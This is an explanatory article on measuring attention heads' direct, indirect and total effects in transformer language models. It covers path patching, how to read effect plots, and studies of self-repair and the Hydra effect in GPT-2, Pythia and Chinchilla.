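- **Indirect effect:** Replace the head's output where it occurs and let the later components respond. After the last layer, subtract the replacement and add the original output.
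- **Total effect:** Replace the head's output where it occurs and leave the replacement in the stream.

In each case, the effect is the clean logit minus the logit after the edit. The edits after the last layer apply at the position of the prediction.

Published descriptions of these effects don't always match. *Successor Heads* uses "direct effect" in its main text for the procedure that its appendix calls the indirect effect. The formula that McGrath and colleagues give for the indirect effect assigns later components the outputs they would have on the replacement prompt. This removes everything those components contributed because of the original text, including contributions that didn't depend on the ablated head. The result can be much larger than the head's indirect effect as defined here, and adding it to the direct effect generally won't give T.

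Gould and colleagues used their procedures to study a head in Pythia-1.4B that moves a sequence forward by one step, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found the tokens on which ablating the head made the model's prediction worse. They then calculated what share of the damage came from tokens where the head was continuing a sequence in this way:

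| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Switching between mean and resample ablation changes each share by about five points at most, while switching between the direct and indirect effect changes it by more than 25 points. Gould and colleagues take this as some evidence that the head's effects on later components matter little for continuing sequences. The pattern doesn't hold when the head favours a later item that isn't the next one, such as "third" after "first", where the share is between 10% and 12% for all the results they list.

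The agreement between mean and resample ablation is encouraging, but it covers only one head, and the percentages don't show how large the effects are. One ablation could do twice as much damage as the other and still produce the same percentages. The rows of the table also can't be added together, because each is a percentage of a different total.

### When the two effects add up

The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total when the final normalisation scale is fixed, but they needn't when it is free to change. Suppose the stream has two entries and only the first counts toward the correct token. A head writes (2, 0) and causes a later head to write another (2, 0), while the rest of the model writes (0, 3). The clean stream is (4, 3), which has length 5. To keep the numbers simple, let the normalisation divide by the length, so the clean logit is 4/5 = 0.8. We replace the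 head's output with zeros, which also makes the later head write nothing:

| Intervention | Final stream | Loss, scale fixed at 5 | Loss, scale free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only | (2, 3) | 0.4 | 0.245 |
| Indirect effect only | (2, 3) | 0.4 | 0.245 |
| Both | (0, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The separate losses are 0.4 each with the scale fixed, for a total of 0.8, but they add up to only 0.49 when the scale is free to change. Removing one of the two contributions shortens the stream, so the normalisation enlarges the one that remains, whereas removing both leaves nothing to enlarge. A single head is usually a much smaller part of the stream than in this example, so the discrepancy should usually be smaller too.

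We don't have to choose between an exact sum and the loss that actually occurs in the model. Let $x'$ be the final stream in the ablated run, $\sigma'$ its scale and $\sigma$ the scale in the clean run. Then the total effect with a free scale is

$$T = \text{direct} + \text{indirect} - w_y \cdot x'\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where the direct and indirect effects use the clean scale. The last term is the change due to the normalisation alone, and we can calculate it from the clean and ablated runs we already have. Rushing and Nanda divide the change in the logit in a similar way. They add up the changes from the ablated head, the later heads and the later MLP layers, and attribute whatever is left to the normalisation.

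### Path patching

The indirect effect combines every route through later components. Path patching measures one chosen route by giving the replacement only to the components on that route. Rushing and Nanda credit the method to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) and suggest it as a way to disturb the model less than replacing a component's output everywhere would.

Suppose we want to know how much head A helps through a later head B:

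1. Run the model on the original text and store every component's output. Run it on the replacement text and store head A's output.
2. Take the clean stream that head B reads, subtract head A's output and add the replacement. Recompute only head B from this edited stream.
3. Run the model on the original text again with head B's recomputed output in place of its clean one, and measure the drop in the correct logit.

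In step 3, we can either let the components after head B respond or freeze them. Letting them respond measures head A's total effect through head B, while freezing them leaves only the part that comes from head B's direct contribution to the answer. A head's direct effect is the simplest case of path patching, where the path runs straight from the head to the output.

We can narrow the route further. Li and Janson describe the model as a graph in which each edge connects one component's output to one input of a later component. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so we can edit the stream for one of them and leave the other two clean. This lets us test whether head A affects where head B attends or what head B copies. In the induction example, the useful route leads into the keys.

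The effects of separate routes don't have to add up to the indirect effect. For example, a later MLP layer might support the right answer if it receives a signal from either head A or head B, and head B repeats head A's signal. Cutting either route alone would change nothing, but cutting both would remove the MLP layer's support. A route with no measured effect may therefore still carry useful information.

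Testing every route also takes much longer than ablating every head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three possible inputs to test. It makes sense to first choose which heads are worth tracing, for example by comparing T with D.

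## Plotting the two numbers and reading where a head falls

We can plot each head as a point, with its direct contribution D on the horizontal axis and its total effect T on the vertical axis, provided that both refer to the same score. The diagonal is the line T = D. Ablating a head on this line lowers the logit by exactly its direct contribution.

It helps to use the same scale on both axes, so that the diagonal rises at 45 degrees. Published plots don't always do this. In Rushing and Nanda's plot for Pythia-410M, the horizontal axis runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and the vertical axis from about −1.2 to 0.2. As a result, their reference line looks much flatter than 45 degrees, and a vertical distance looks smaller than an equal horizontal one.

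A point can stand for a whole head, with D and T averaged over many tokens. Rushing and Nanda drew such a plot for Pythia-1B from 1 million tokens of the Pile, and most of the average direct contributions lie within a few tenths of a logit of zero. A point can also stand for a single token, in which case the whole plot describes one head. They plotted four heads of Pythia-410M this way, with 5,000 tokens each, and needed axes from −4 to 4. A head's averaged point is the mean of its token points.

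### What the vertical gap contains

Let D′ be the direct contribution of the output that replaces the head's own, and let I be the indirect effect. With the normalisation scale fixed,

$$T = (D - D') + I.$$

If the replacement contributes nothing to the correct token, D′ is zero and T − D = I. The vertical distance from the diagonal to the point is then the net indirect effect, which is positive above the line and negative below it. The shortest distance to the line is smaller by a factor of about 1.4 and has no useful meaning here.

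Whether D′ is close to zero depends on the replacement text. McGrath and colleagues used prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and took replacements from other prompts in the same dataset. A replacement from a prompt about another baseball player would still support "baseball". If D is 1.0, D′ is 0.2 and no later component responds to the ablation, then T is 0.8. The point (1.0, 0.8) lies below the diagonal, as if later components had compensated for part of the removed contribution. Plotting D − D′ instead of D on the horizontal axis moves the point to (0.8, 0.8), on the diagonal.

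With mean ablation, the same correction moves the invented head that always adds 0.4 to the logit of "the" from (0.4, 0) to the origin. The disadvantage is that the horizontal position then shows what the ablation removed instead of what the head contributed in the ordinary run.

If the final normalisation is free to change, we also have to subtract N, the amount that rescaling adds to the logit in the ablated run:

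$$T - (D - D') = I - N.$$

If the ablation shrinks the stream and the remaining logit is positive, N is positive and the point moves down.

Rushing and Nanda derive this term for a head that has only the final normalisation after it, so that I is zero. Suppose such a head contributes 0.5 to a clean logit of 10, D′ is zero, and the clean scale is 1.02 times the ablated one. Without rescaling, the logit would fall to 9.5. Rescaling adds 2% of 9.5, or 0.19, so T is 0.31. The head falls well below the diagonal although no later component could have compensated for it. This can happen to last-layer heads in Pythia-1B, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, and Rushing and Nanda find some of them on the repaired side of the line.

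We can remove N by holding the final scale at its clean value in the ablated run too. The gap then measures only the response of later components, but T is no longer the loss the ablation would cause in the real model.

### Five invented heads

For the following heads, D′ is zero and the scale is fixed, so the gap is the net indirect effect.

| Head | D | T | T − D | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
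| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | On the diagonal |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Below the diagonal |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Far above the diagonal |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | Below the diagonal and the horizontal axis |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | Above the diagonal |

Ablating head 1 removes its direct contribution of 1.0. The later components' contributions still add up to the same total as before, so head 1 has no net indirect effect.

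After we ablate head 2, later components contribute 0.7 more to the correct token than they did in the clean run, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A backup head might have supplied the 0.7, or a later component that had been writing −0.7 in response to head 2 might have stopped. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this second case, called erasure, with the same proportions. In their example, one component adds x to a logit, a later one that depends on it adds −0.7x, and ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Both explanations give the point (1.0, 0.3), so we can't tell from the plot which is right.

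Head 3 writes almost nothing toward the correct token, but later components contribute 0.85 less without it. The first-layer head in the Ada Lovelace example has a direct contribution of exactly zero, so it would lie on the vertical axis if we ablate it at earlier positions as well as the last one. Rushing and Nanda label this part of their plot "Breakage". The label is a useful warning that later components may do worse because the replacement output disturbed them, and not only because they needed what the head supplied.

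Ablating head 4 raises the correct token's logit by 0.1. The ablation removes 0.8, but the later components' contribution grows by 0.9, so they overcorrect. Head 4 is among the more helpful heads in the table by D alone, but would seem slightly harmful by T alone.

Head 5 directly lowers the correct token's logit, as L10H7 does in the names task. If no later component responded, ablating head 5 would raise the logit by 1.0, giving a T of −1.0. The logit rises by only 0.4 because the later components then contribute 0.6 less to it. They offset part of the change, as they did for head 2, but here the change was an improvement.

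Head 5 lies above the diagonal even though it is self-repaired. The rule that points below the diagonal are repaired therefore holds only when D is positive. A rule that works for both signs is that partly repaired heads lie between the diagonal and the horizontal axis, where

$$0 < \frac{T}{D} < 1.$$

Later components offset a fraction 1 − T/D of the direct contribution, which is 70% for head 2, 60% for head 5 and about 113% for head 4, where they overcorrect. For head 3 the formula gives −1,700%, which means little because D is so close to zero. Rushing and Nanda had the same problem when they averaged the effect of the normalisation as a percentage of direct contributions, and the vertical axis of the resulting plot runs from −15,000% to 15,000%.

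The diagonal and the two axes divide the plot into six regions:

| Where T lies | Positive D | Negative D |
|---|---|---|
| Further from zero than D, with the same sign | Later components do worse without the head, as with (0.05, 0.9) | Later components do better without the head, as with (−1.0, −1.5) |
| Between zero and D | Later components make good part of the loss, as with (1.0, 0.3) | Later components offset part of the gain, as with (−1.0, −0.4) |
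| On the other side of zero from D | The logit rises although the head supported the token, as with (0.8, −0.1) | The logit falls although the head opposed the token, as with (−1.0, 0.2) |

The last row has more than one possible interpretation, because the numbers show how much the later components' contribution changes but not why. A head at (−1.0, 0.2) may directly reduce support for the correct token but supply information that later components turn into 1.2 of support. In that case the head is useful on balance, and "overcorrection" would poorly describe what happens when we ablate it. Similarly, head 4's output might cause later components to contribute 0.9 less support in the ordinary run, with no component acting as its backup.

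### What a point on the diagonal can hide

The gap is a net figure, so a head on the diagonal may still have large effects on later components. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 directly, and an MLP layer turns its output into another 0.5. When we ablate the head, the MLP layer's 0.5 disappears too, but a backup head adds 0.5 that it didn't add before. The total effect is

$$T = 1.0 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 1.0.$$

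The head lands on the same point as head 1. Two later components depend on it, and someone studying how the model works would want to know about both. Similarly, head 2's gap of −0.7 could combine 0.4 of indirect help with 1.1 of repair. To separate the parts, we have to see how each later component's own contribution changes.

Averaging over tokens can also hide effects. A head might have points at (2.0, 1.0) on one token and (0.0, 1.0) on another. On the first token, later components compensate for half of the head's direct contribution, and on the second, the head's entire contribution is indirect. The average is (1.0, 1.0), so a plot with one point per head would show no indirect effect for this head.

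Cancellation is worse if D changes sign between tokens. Suppose a head lies at (1.0, 0.4) on half of its tokens and at (−1.0, −0.4) on the rest. Later components offset 60% of its direct contribution every time, but the averaged point is at the origin. We can avoid this by averaging only over tokens on which D is large and positive, which is close to what Rushing and Nanda do with their top 2% of tokens. The result describes only those tokens, so we shouldn't compare it directly with a plot averaged over all text.

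A plot with one point per token can also reveal patterns that an average can't. If later components always make good a fraction f of the direct contribution, then

$$T = (1 - f)D,$$

and the points lie along a line through the origin that is flatter than the diagonal. If later components instead contribute a fixed amount h less whenever the head is missing, then

$$T = D + h,$$

and the points lie along a line parallel to the diagonal. With an average D of 1.0, both f = 0.5 and h = −0.5 put the head's averaged point at (1.0, 0.5). The first case suggests a response that grows with the head's direct contribution, while in the second the later components respond by the same amount even when the head writes nothing toward the token.

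Real plots are much less tidy than either line. For some heads, Rushing and Nanda found no clear correlation between the direct contribution and the change in the logit. This isn't surprising if a head's direct contributions are all small. But if D varies a lot while T stays near zero, the points form a flat band along the horizontal axis, and nearly complete repair is a plausible explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest this explanation for L20H14, one of the four Pythia-410M heads.

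### Reading plots with other axes

Rushing and Nanda also plot the direct contribution on the horizontal axis, but their vertical axis shows the ablated logit minus the clean logit, which is −T, so their plot is upside down relative to the one described above. Heads with no net indirect effect lie on the line y = −x, and self-repaired heads lie between this line and the horizontal axis. When D is positive, the repaired region is above the line and the "Breakage" region is below it.

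Their own example is a head with a direct contribution of 0.5, whose ablation changes the correct logit by −0.2. They calculate self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

On their plot, the head is at (0.5, −0.2), 0.3 above the line. On a plot of T against D, it is at (0.5, 0.2), 0.3 below the diagonal. In our notation, their formula is (D − D′) − T, so it measures how far a point lies below the diagonal after correcting for the replacement.

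This measure of self-repair needs the same care when D is negative. For head 5 it gives −0.6, although later components offset 60% of what the head did. For a head at (−1.0, −1.5) it gives +0.5, although later components offset nothing, and removing the head raises the logit by more than the head was directly subtracting. Rushing and Nanda expect negative self-repair for heads with negative direct contributions. When D is positive and the result is negative, they regard it as breakage in later components.

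The axis label "Logit Difference" could also mislead. In the plots for single heads, it means the difference between one token's logits in two runs, whereas in work on the names task it means the difference between two tokens' logits in one run.

McGrath and colleagues compare the unembedding impact and the ablation impact of whole attention and MLP layers. The unembedding impact corresponds to D, and their equation for the ablation impact gives −T. A layer with the same numbers as head 2 would have an unembedding impact of 1.0 and an ablation impact of −0.3.

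Their figure comparing the two must reverse the equation's sign for the ablation impact, so that it shows the clean logit minus the ablated one, which is T. The caption reports that the unembedding impact is larger for most prompts and layers, "contrary to expectations". The expectation was that T would be at least as large as D. With the equation's sign, any layer that helps on both measures has a positive unembedding impact and a negative ablation impact. The unembedding impact would then be larger whether or not later layers compensated, so the result would not be surprising.

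The web tutorial *Hydra Effect*, which sets out to repeat the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, interprets the figure the same way. According to the tutorial, the points would follow the diagonal if later layers didn't compensate, and points below the diagonal show repair.

Reproducing the figure from the published equation requires flipping the sign. Otherwise, a layer with the same numbers as head 1 lands at (1.0, −1.0), far below the diagonal, and appears heavily overcorrected even though it has no net indirect effect.

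The same paper's formal definition of the direct effect has a similar problem. It equals the replacement's contribution minus the original's, D′ − D. With zero ablation this is −D, but McGrath and colleagues equate it with the unembedding impact, which is D. If we took both effects from the formal definitions, we would plot −T against −D, which rotates the plot by 180 degrees. The diagonal stays where it is, but head 2 moves to (−1.0, −0.3), close to head 5's original position, and we might mistake a helpful head for a harmful one.

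McGrath and colleagues also plot direct effects against what they call the compensatory effect, which is the sum of the changes (ablated minus clean) in later layers' direct contributions after an ablation. With D′ at zero and the scale fixed, it equals D − T. A layer on the diagonal of this plot has a compensatory effect equal to D, so later layers have fully offset the loss. Layers with no net indirect effect lie on the horizontal axis instead of on the diagonal. If the points follow a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, T is 30% of D.

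The following table gives the positions of three of the invented heads under each convention:

| Across | Upward | No net indirect effect | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | T | y = x | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.05, 0.9) | (−1.0, −0.4) |
| D | Change in logit, −T | y = −x | (1.0, −0.3) | (0.05, −0.9) | (−1.0, 0.4) |
| −D | −T | y = x | (−1.0, −0.3) | (−0.05, −0.9) | (1.0, 0.4) |
| D | Compensatory effect, D − T | y = 0 | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.05, −0.85) | (−1.0, −0.6) |

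If a paper leaves the signs unclear, they are easiest to settle by finding a component that the text describes as directly helpful and harmful to remove. D and T are both positive for such a component, so its position shows which axes the plot has reversed. A plot of the compensatory effect needs a separate check, because the same component can lie on either side of the horizontal axis.

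## Heads above the diagonal and how to trace their indirect help

When a head with a positive direct contribution lies above the diagonal, later components contribute less to predicting the correct token if the head is removed. The height above the diagonal measures how much less, but it doesn't show which components are responsible or whether they were using the head's output. To find out, we have to trace that output to where later components read it. A later attention head can read it through its queries, keys or values, and an MLP layer can read it as part of its input.

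### How a later component can use a head's output

Queries and keys determine where a head attends. If $q$ is the query at the current position, $k_t$ is the key at position $t$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the head works, the score of position $t$ and its attention weight are

$$s_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

An earlier head that writes at the current position can change $q$, and therefore the scores of all positions. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the earlier head affects them through $q$ only if it changes some scores more than others. An earlier head that writes at position $t$ changes only the key at $t$, and so only that position's score.

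Suppose a later head attends only to "Mary" and "John" and copies what it attends to. It adds 3 times the difference between its two attention weights to the logit difference between the names. An earlier head's output lowers the score of "John" by 2:

| | Score of "Mary" | Score of "John" | Attention weights | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 2.28 |
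| Without the earlier head | 2 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

The earlier head has a total effect of 2.28 and a direct contribution of zero. It needn't carry any information about "Mary" at all.

This kind of help is easy to miss when several heads provide it, because attention weights can't exceed one. Suppose the two names would tie, but two earlier heads each lower the score of "John" by 6. Removing either one still leaves 99.8% of the attention on "Mary", and the loss is about 0.015. Removing both results in a loss of 3.0. Each head alone would lie almost at the origin of the plot, so heads with similar attention patterns are worth ablating as a group.

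Values are simpler. If an earlier head writes a vector $o$ at position $t$, and a later head attends there with weight $a_t$, the later head turns $o$ into

$$\frac{a_t \,(w_y \cdot W_O W_V\, o)}{\sigma \rho}$$

of support for the correct token. Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the later head's value and output matrices, and $\rho$ is the scale of the normalisation that the stream passes through before the later head reads it. With the attention weights and both scales fixed, this is linear, so we can calculate it from the clean run in much the same way as a direct contribution. There is no equally simple formula for queries and keys, because of the softmax.

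An MLP layer can respond to a combination of inputs, so the indirect effects of those inputs can add up to more than the layer contributes. Suppose a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, its activation equals the excess, and each unit of activation adds 1.6 to the correct logit. The neuron gets 0.8 from an attention head and 0.7 from the rest of the stream, so its activation is 0.5 and it adds 0.8 to the logit. If we remove either source, the input falls below 1 and the neuron adds nothing. Each source therefore has an indirect effect of 0.8 through this neuron, and the two effects sum to 1.6, twice what the neuron adds.

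### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The first-layer head in the Ada Lovelace example is a previous-token head, and it helps by contributing to the induction head's keys. The induction head copies "Lovelace", and could do so without the previous-token head if something else directed its attention to the right position.

GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds. Wang and colleagues ran it on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads that attended most strongly from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. The test comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), who define an induction head as one that shows this second attention pattern and also contributes positively to the logit of the token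 it predicts.

Attention patterns don't show whether the second pair of heads depends on the first, so Wang and colleagues also used path patching on the names task. They changed each earlier head's output and let the change reach the induction heads only through the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Patching L2H2 and L4H11 this way caused the main drops in the logit difference. Patching through the induction heads' queries at the second "John" had no significant effect.

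Rushing and Nanda informally observe that later components don't seem to make up for the loss of previous-token or induction heads. They suggest this may be because models need these heads on all kinds of text. The observation is consistent with these heads lying on or above the diagonal, but Rushing and Nanda give no measurements to support it.

### From the repeated name to the answer

In the names task, induction heads are part of a longer chain. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the name movers write at the final "to" and attend to "Mary" more than to either "John". Wang and colleagues wanted to know what causes this preference.

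They could narrow down the route before running any experiments. Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the values seemed unlikely to explain the effect. The key at "Mary" can't reflect the second "John", because the model computes it only from the text up to "Mary". This left the name movers' queries at "to" as the likely route.

Path patching every earlier head into those queries identified four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the name that appears twice. On average, they put 51% of their attention on the second occurrence of that name. Their direct effects are small, since path patching directly to the logits had large effects only for a few heads in the last layers. But patching all four into the name movers' queries moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

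Repeating the search one step further back each time gave the following chain:

| Heads | Where they write | What they affect next |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (L2H2, L4H11) | The token after the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads (L5H5, L6H9) and duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L3H0) | The second "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Queries of the name movers |
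| Name movers (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | The final "to" | The logits |

Duplicate-token heads attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. They and the induction heads detect in parallel that "John" is a repeat. This is unusual for an induction head, which would normally predict the token after the first "John". In this prompt that token is "and", which doesn't help. One guess, given in TransformerLens, is that the model already had induction heads for their usual purpose, and training reused them because they also respond only to repeated tokens.

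The same heads can also help through one route and do harm through another. The duplicate-token heads raise the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' values, but Wang and colleagues found that they lower it through those heads' keys. A duplicate-token head's total effect combines the two, so it can be smaller than the helpful effect alone.

The TransformerLens tutorial gets a similar picture with much less work. It starts from the prompt in which Mary gives the bag, where the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is negative. It then copies in one head's output at a time from a second prompt, in which John gives the bag, and measures how far the logit difference moves back toward its value on that second prompt. A transfer that fully restored the difference would move its average over the tutorial's eight prompts from −3.55 to 3.55.

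For each head, the tutorial also transfers the values and the attention weights separately. L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 matter through their values, while L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 and L9H9 matter through where they attend. The two partial effects add up to roughly the effect of the whole output. We can tell from this whether to investigate a head's values or its attention weights, but not which earlier heads supply the information. This method takes three runs per head, or 432 for GPT-2 small, while path patching every pair of heads through all three inputs would take more than 28,000.

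### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the four heads' whole output with their output on altered sentences. For example, swapping the names in the first clause keeps "John" as the repeated name but changes where it first appears. Making Mary the giver changes both the repeated name and the position. Using random names in the same positions keeps the position but makes the name irrelevant.

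The mean logit difference after each replacement was:

| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Same position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 (as in the clean run) | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, and position matters more. Wang and colleagues approximate the six results by

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,N,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other one, and $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, a random or the other name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

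With both inverted, the logit difference falls by 6.71, almost twice its original size. This drop is larger than losing the four heads would cause, because the replacement steers the name movers toward the wrong name. Setting $P$ and $N$ to zero in the formula gives a logit difference of zero, which would be a drop of about 3.5. This is an extrapolation, since none of the altered sentences made the position uninformative. The estimate still puts the group far above the diagonal, with a small direct contribution and a total effect about as large as the model's whole preference for "Mary".

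The position information comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position was different, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did after the corresponding change to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of the effect. The name itself must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads another way. They attend to the second "John", so perhaps they copy it from there.

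Wang and colleagues don't know exactly how the heads encode position, but they expect the heads to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Lengthening the start of the sentence without changing that distance only changed the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.57.

### Early layers

The S-inhibition heads are in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, and the heads that supply them are in earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues found a similar trend with depth in their 7-billion-parameter model. Over 1,209 factual prompts, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effect of ablating very late layers was almost entirely direct.

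The architecture explains some of this. Everything after an early layer can read its output, while the last layers have little or nothing after them. An early layer also has less information about the text's meaning, so its output can rarely directly favor the right answer. McGrath and colleagues describe a general pattern in which components inside a circuit have large indirect effects and those at its end have large direct effects.

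Their result is limited evidence about single heads. They ablated all of a layer's heads together, and their effects may have cancelled or reinforced one another. They also ablated only at the position of the prediction, which leaves out the useful work of previous-token heads.

We also don't know how much of an early layer's total effect comes from information that later layers need for the particular prompt. Some of the effect may be what Rushing and Nanda call breakage, but they don't study it further, so it's unclear how common breakage is in early layers. They do warn that ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, where its behaviour is hard to predict.

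The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, MLP 0, is an example of this problem. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, ablating it destroys the model's performance in general. The tutorial's best guess is that later layers read a token's identity mostly from this layer's output instead of from the embedding. If so, the later layers do use MLP 0, but its large total effect on the names task is almost no evidence of how the model picks the right name, since the effect would be just as large on a task about dates.

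### Telling use from disturbance

A better test replaces the head's output with its output on a closely matched prompt. It has four steps:

1. Choose a second prompt that has the same length and structure but differs in one respect that changes the answer. Replace the head's output with its output on this prompt and measure the loss.
2. Give the same replacement to one later component at a time by path patching, to find out which ones carry the loss.
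3. Check that those components change in the way the explanation predicts. If a head is supposed to steer attention away from "John", the patch should increase attention to "John".
4. As a control, take a replacement from a prompt that differs only in ways that shouldn't matter. The logit should hardly change.

Suppose heads P and Q both have a direct contribution of 0.05 and a total effect of 0.9 under resample ablation. They lie on the same point, but the test could separate them:

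| Test | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a replacement from unrelated text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss with a replacement from the matched prompt | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Loss when only a name mover's queries receive the matched replacement | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Name mover's attention to the wrong name (0.12 in the clean run) | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Head P supplies something that distinguishes the two prompts, and the name mover uses it. Removing head Q may only disturb the model, but Q could also supply something the model needs on both prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. Comparing matched prompts can't detect this, because that part of Q's output is the same in both.

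We can look for it with a different pair of prompts. For example, to test whether head Q indicates that a name is due, we could compare "John gave the bag to" with "John took the bag and", after which a name is unlikely. If head Q still has no effect with several such pairs, disturbance becomes the more plausible explanation. A total effect that is large under zero ablation but nearly disappears under resample ablation is also suspicious.

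TransformerLens describes the same trade-off in its choice of prompts. Changing only the giver's name excludes everything the two prompts share from the comparison, including the knowledge that "John" and "Mary" are names. Adding random noise to a name's embedding instead saves the work of finding a matched prompt, but the noise may disrupt the model in ways that a real sentence wouldn't, which would bring back the problem we were trying to avoid.

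The S-inhibition heads pass this test unusually well. Swapping in their output from a sentence with a longer beginning did no harm, so later components still work when the replacement contains the right information. Swapping in output with the wrong name and position made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", whereas disturbance alone would more likely have left it without a clear preference. The name movers' attention also shifted to "John", as expected if the S-inhibition heads normally keep it away.

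An explanation of this kind should also let us predict how the model behaves on new text. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

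The prediction was right, but it is weaker evidence than the patching results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the heads. When both names are repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the paper's account of the original task doesn't cover.

### Indirect help in a newer model

Gao and Gao's 2026 experiment on the label-collecting heads of Qwen3-4B also suits this kind of test, because their altered prompt differed from the original only in the class of one example. If we treat the loss they measured with the late layers blocked as an estimate of the direct part, the twenty heads together lie at about (0.39, 1.08), well above the diagonal. The true direct part could differ somewhat, because blocking the late layers doesn't necessarily stop the twenty heads from affecting one another or the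 MLP layers between them. We also can't tell how much of the remaining 0.69 went through the late attention layers and how much through the late MLP layers, because both were blocked together. To trace it as far as Wang and colleagues traced "John", we would need to patch individual late heads through their queries, keys and values. That would be a much larger search in Qwen3-4B, where the direct contribution alone is spread over dozens of heads.

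## Heads below the diagonal and how much of their loss is made good

Two papers provide most of the evidence on how much of the loss the rest of the model makes up for when we ablate a directly helpful head below the diagonal. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and estimated that the model made up for about 70% of the loss for layers in the middle of the network. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads and found that no single percentage applies to all of them.

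### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, each of which stopped just before the fact. For each prompt, they measured the direct contribution and the ablation loss of every attention and MLP layer.

The direct contribution was usually the larger of the two measures, and they correlated weakly except in late layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network,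 so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting the compensatory effect (D − T, the sum of these later changes on a prompt) from the layer's direct contribution. The line fitted well only at intermediate layers, and best at layer 23, where the direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that later layers restore about 70% of the loss where the effect is strongest.

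The 92% and the 70% measure different things. If a layer contributes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts and later layers restore 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the direct contribution explains all of the variance in the amount restored, but only 20% of the loss is made good. The 92% therefore means that compensation at layer 23 was predictable, not that it was nearly complete.

The slope also differs from the share restored when the line doesn't pass through the origin. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.3, later layers would restore 1.0 when D is 1.0 (100%) and 1.7 when D is 2.0 (85%). Later layers can therefore fully repair the loss on some prompts even when the slope is below one.

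D predicts the compensation well but the total effect poorly because T is what remains after the compensation. The more complete the compensation, the less T depends on D. Suppose the slope at layer 23 were exactly 0.7. A fit that explains 92% of the variance in D − T would then explain only about 68% of the variance in T, with the same data and the same scatter. If the slope were 1.0, D would explain none of the variance in T. The correlation on a plot of T against D, including the single-head plots, can therefore be weak even when the response is regular.

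### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating a whole layer was too drastic and that ablating single heads might give clearer results. They also wanted to know whether repair occurs on text in general. They ablated heads one at a time in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. Most of the experiments used 1 million tokens per model, with fewer for Llama-7B.

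In Pythia-1B, many heads fall on the repaired side of the diagonal when averaged over all tokens. The other models also have many repaired heads in their later layers, but the amount of repair differs a lot between heads in the same layer. Repair is incomplete on average, so ablating a repaired head still causes a small but noticeable loss.

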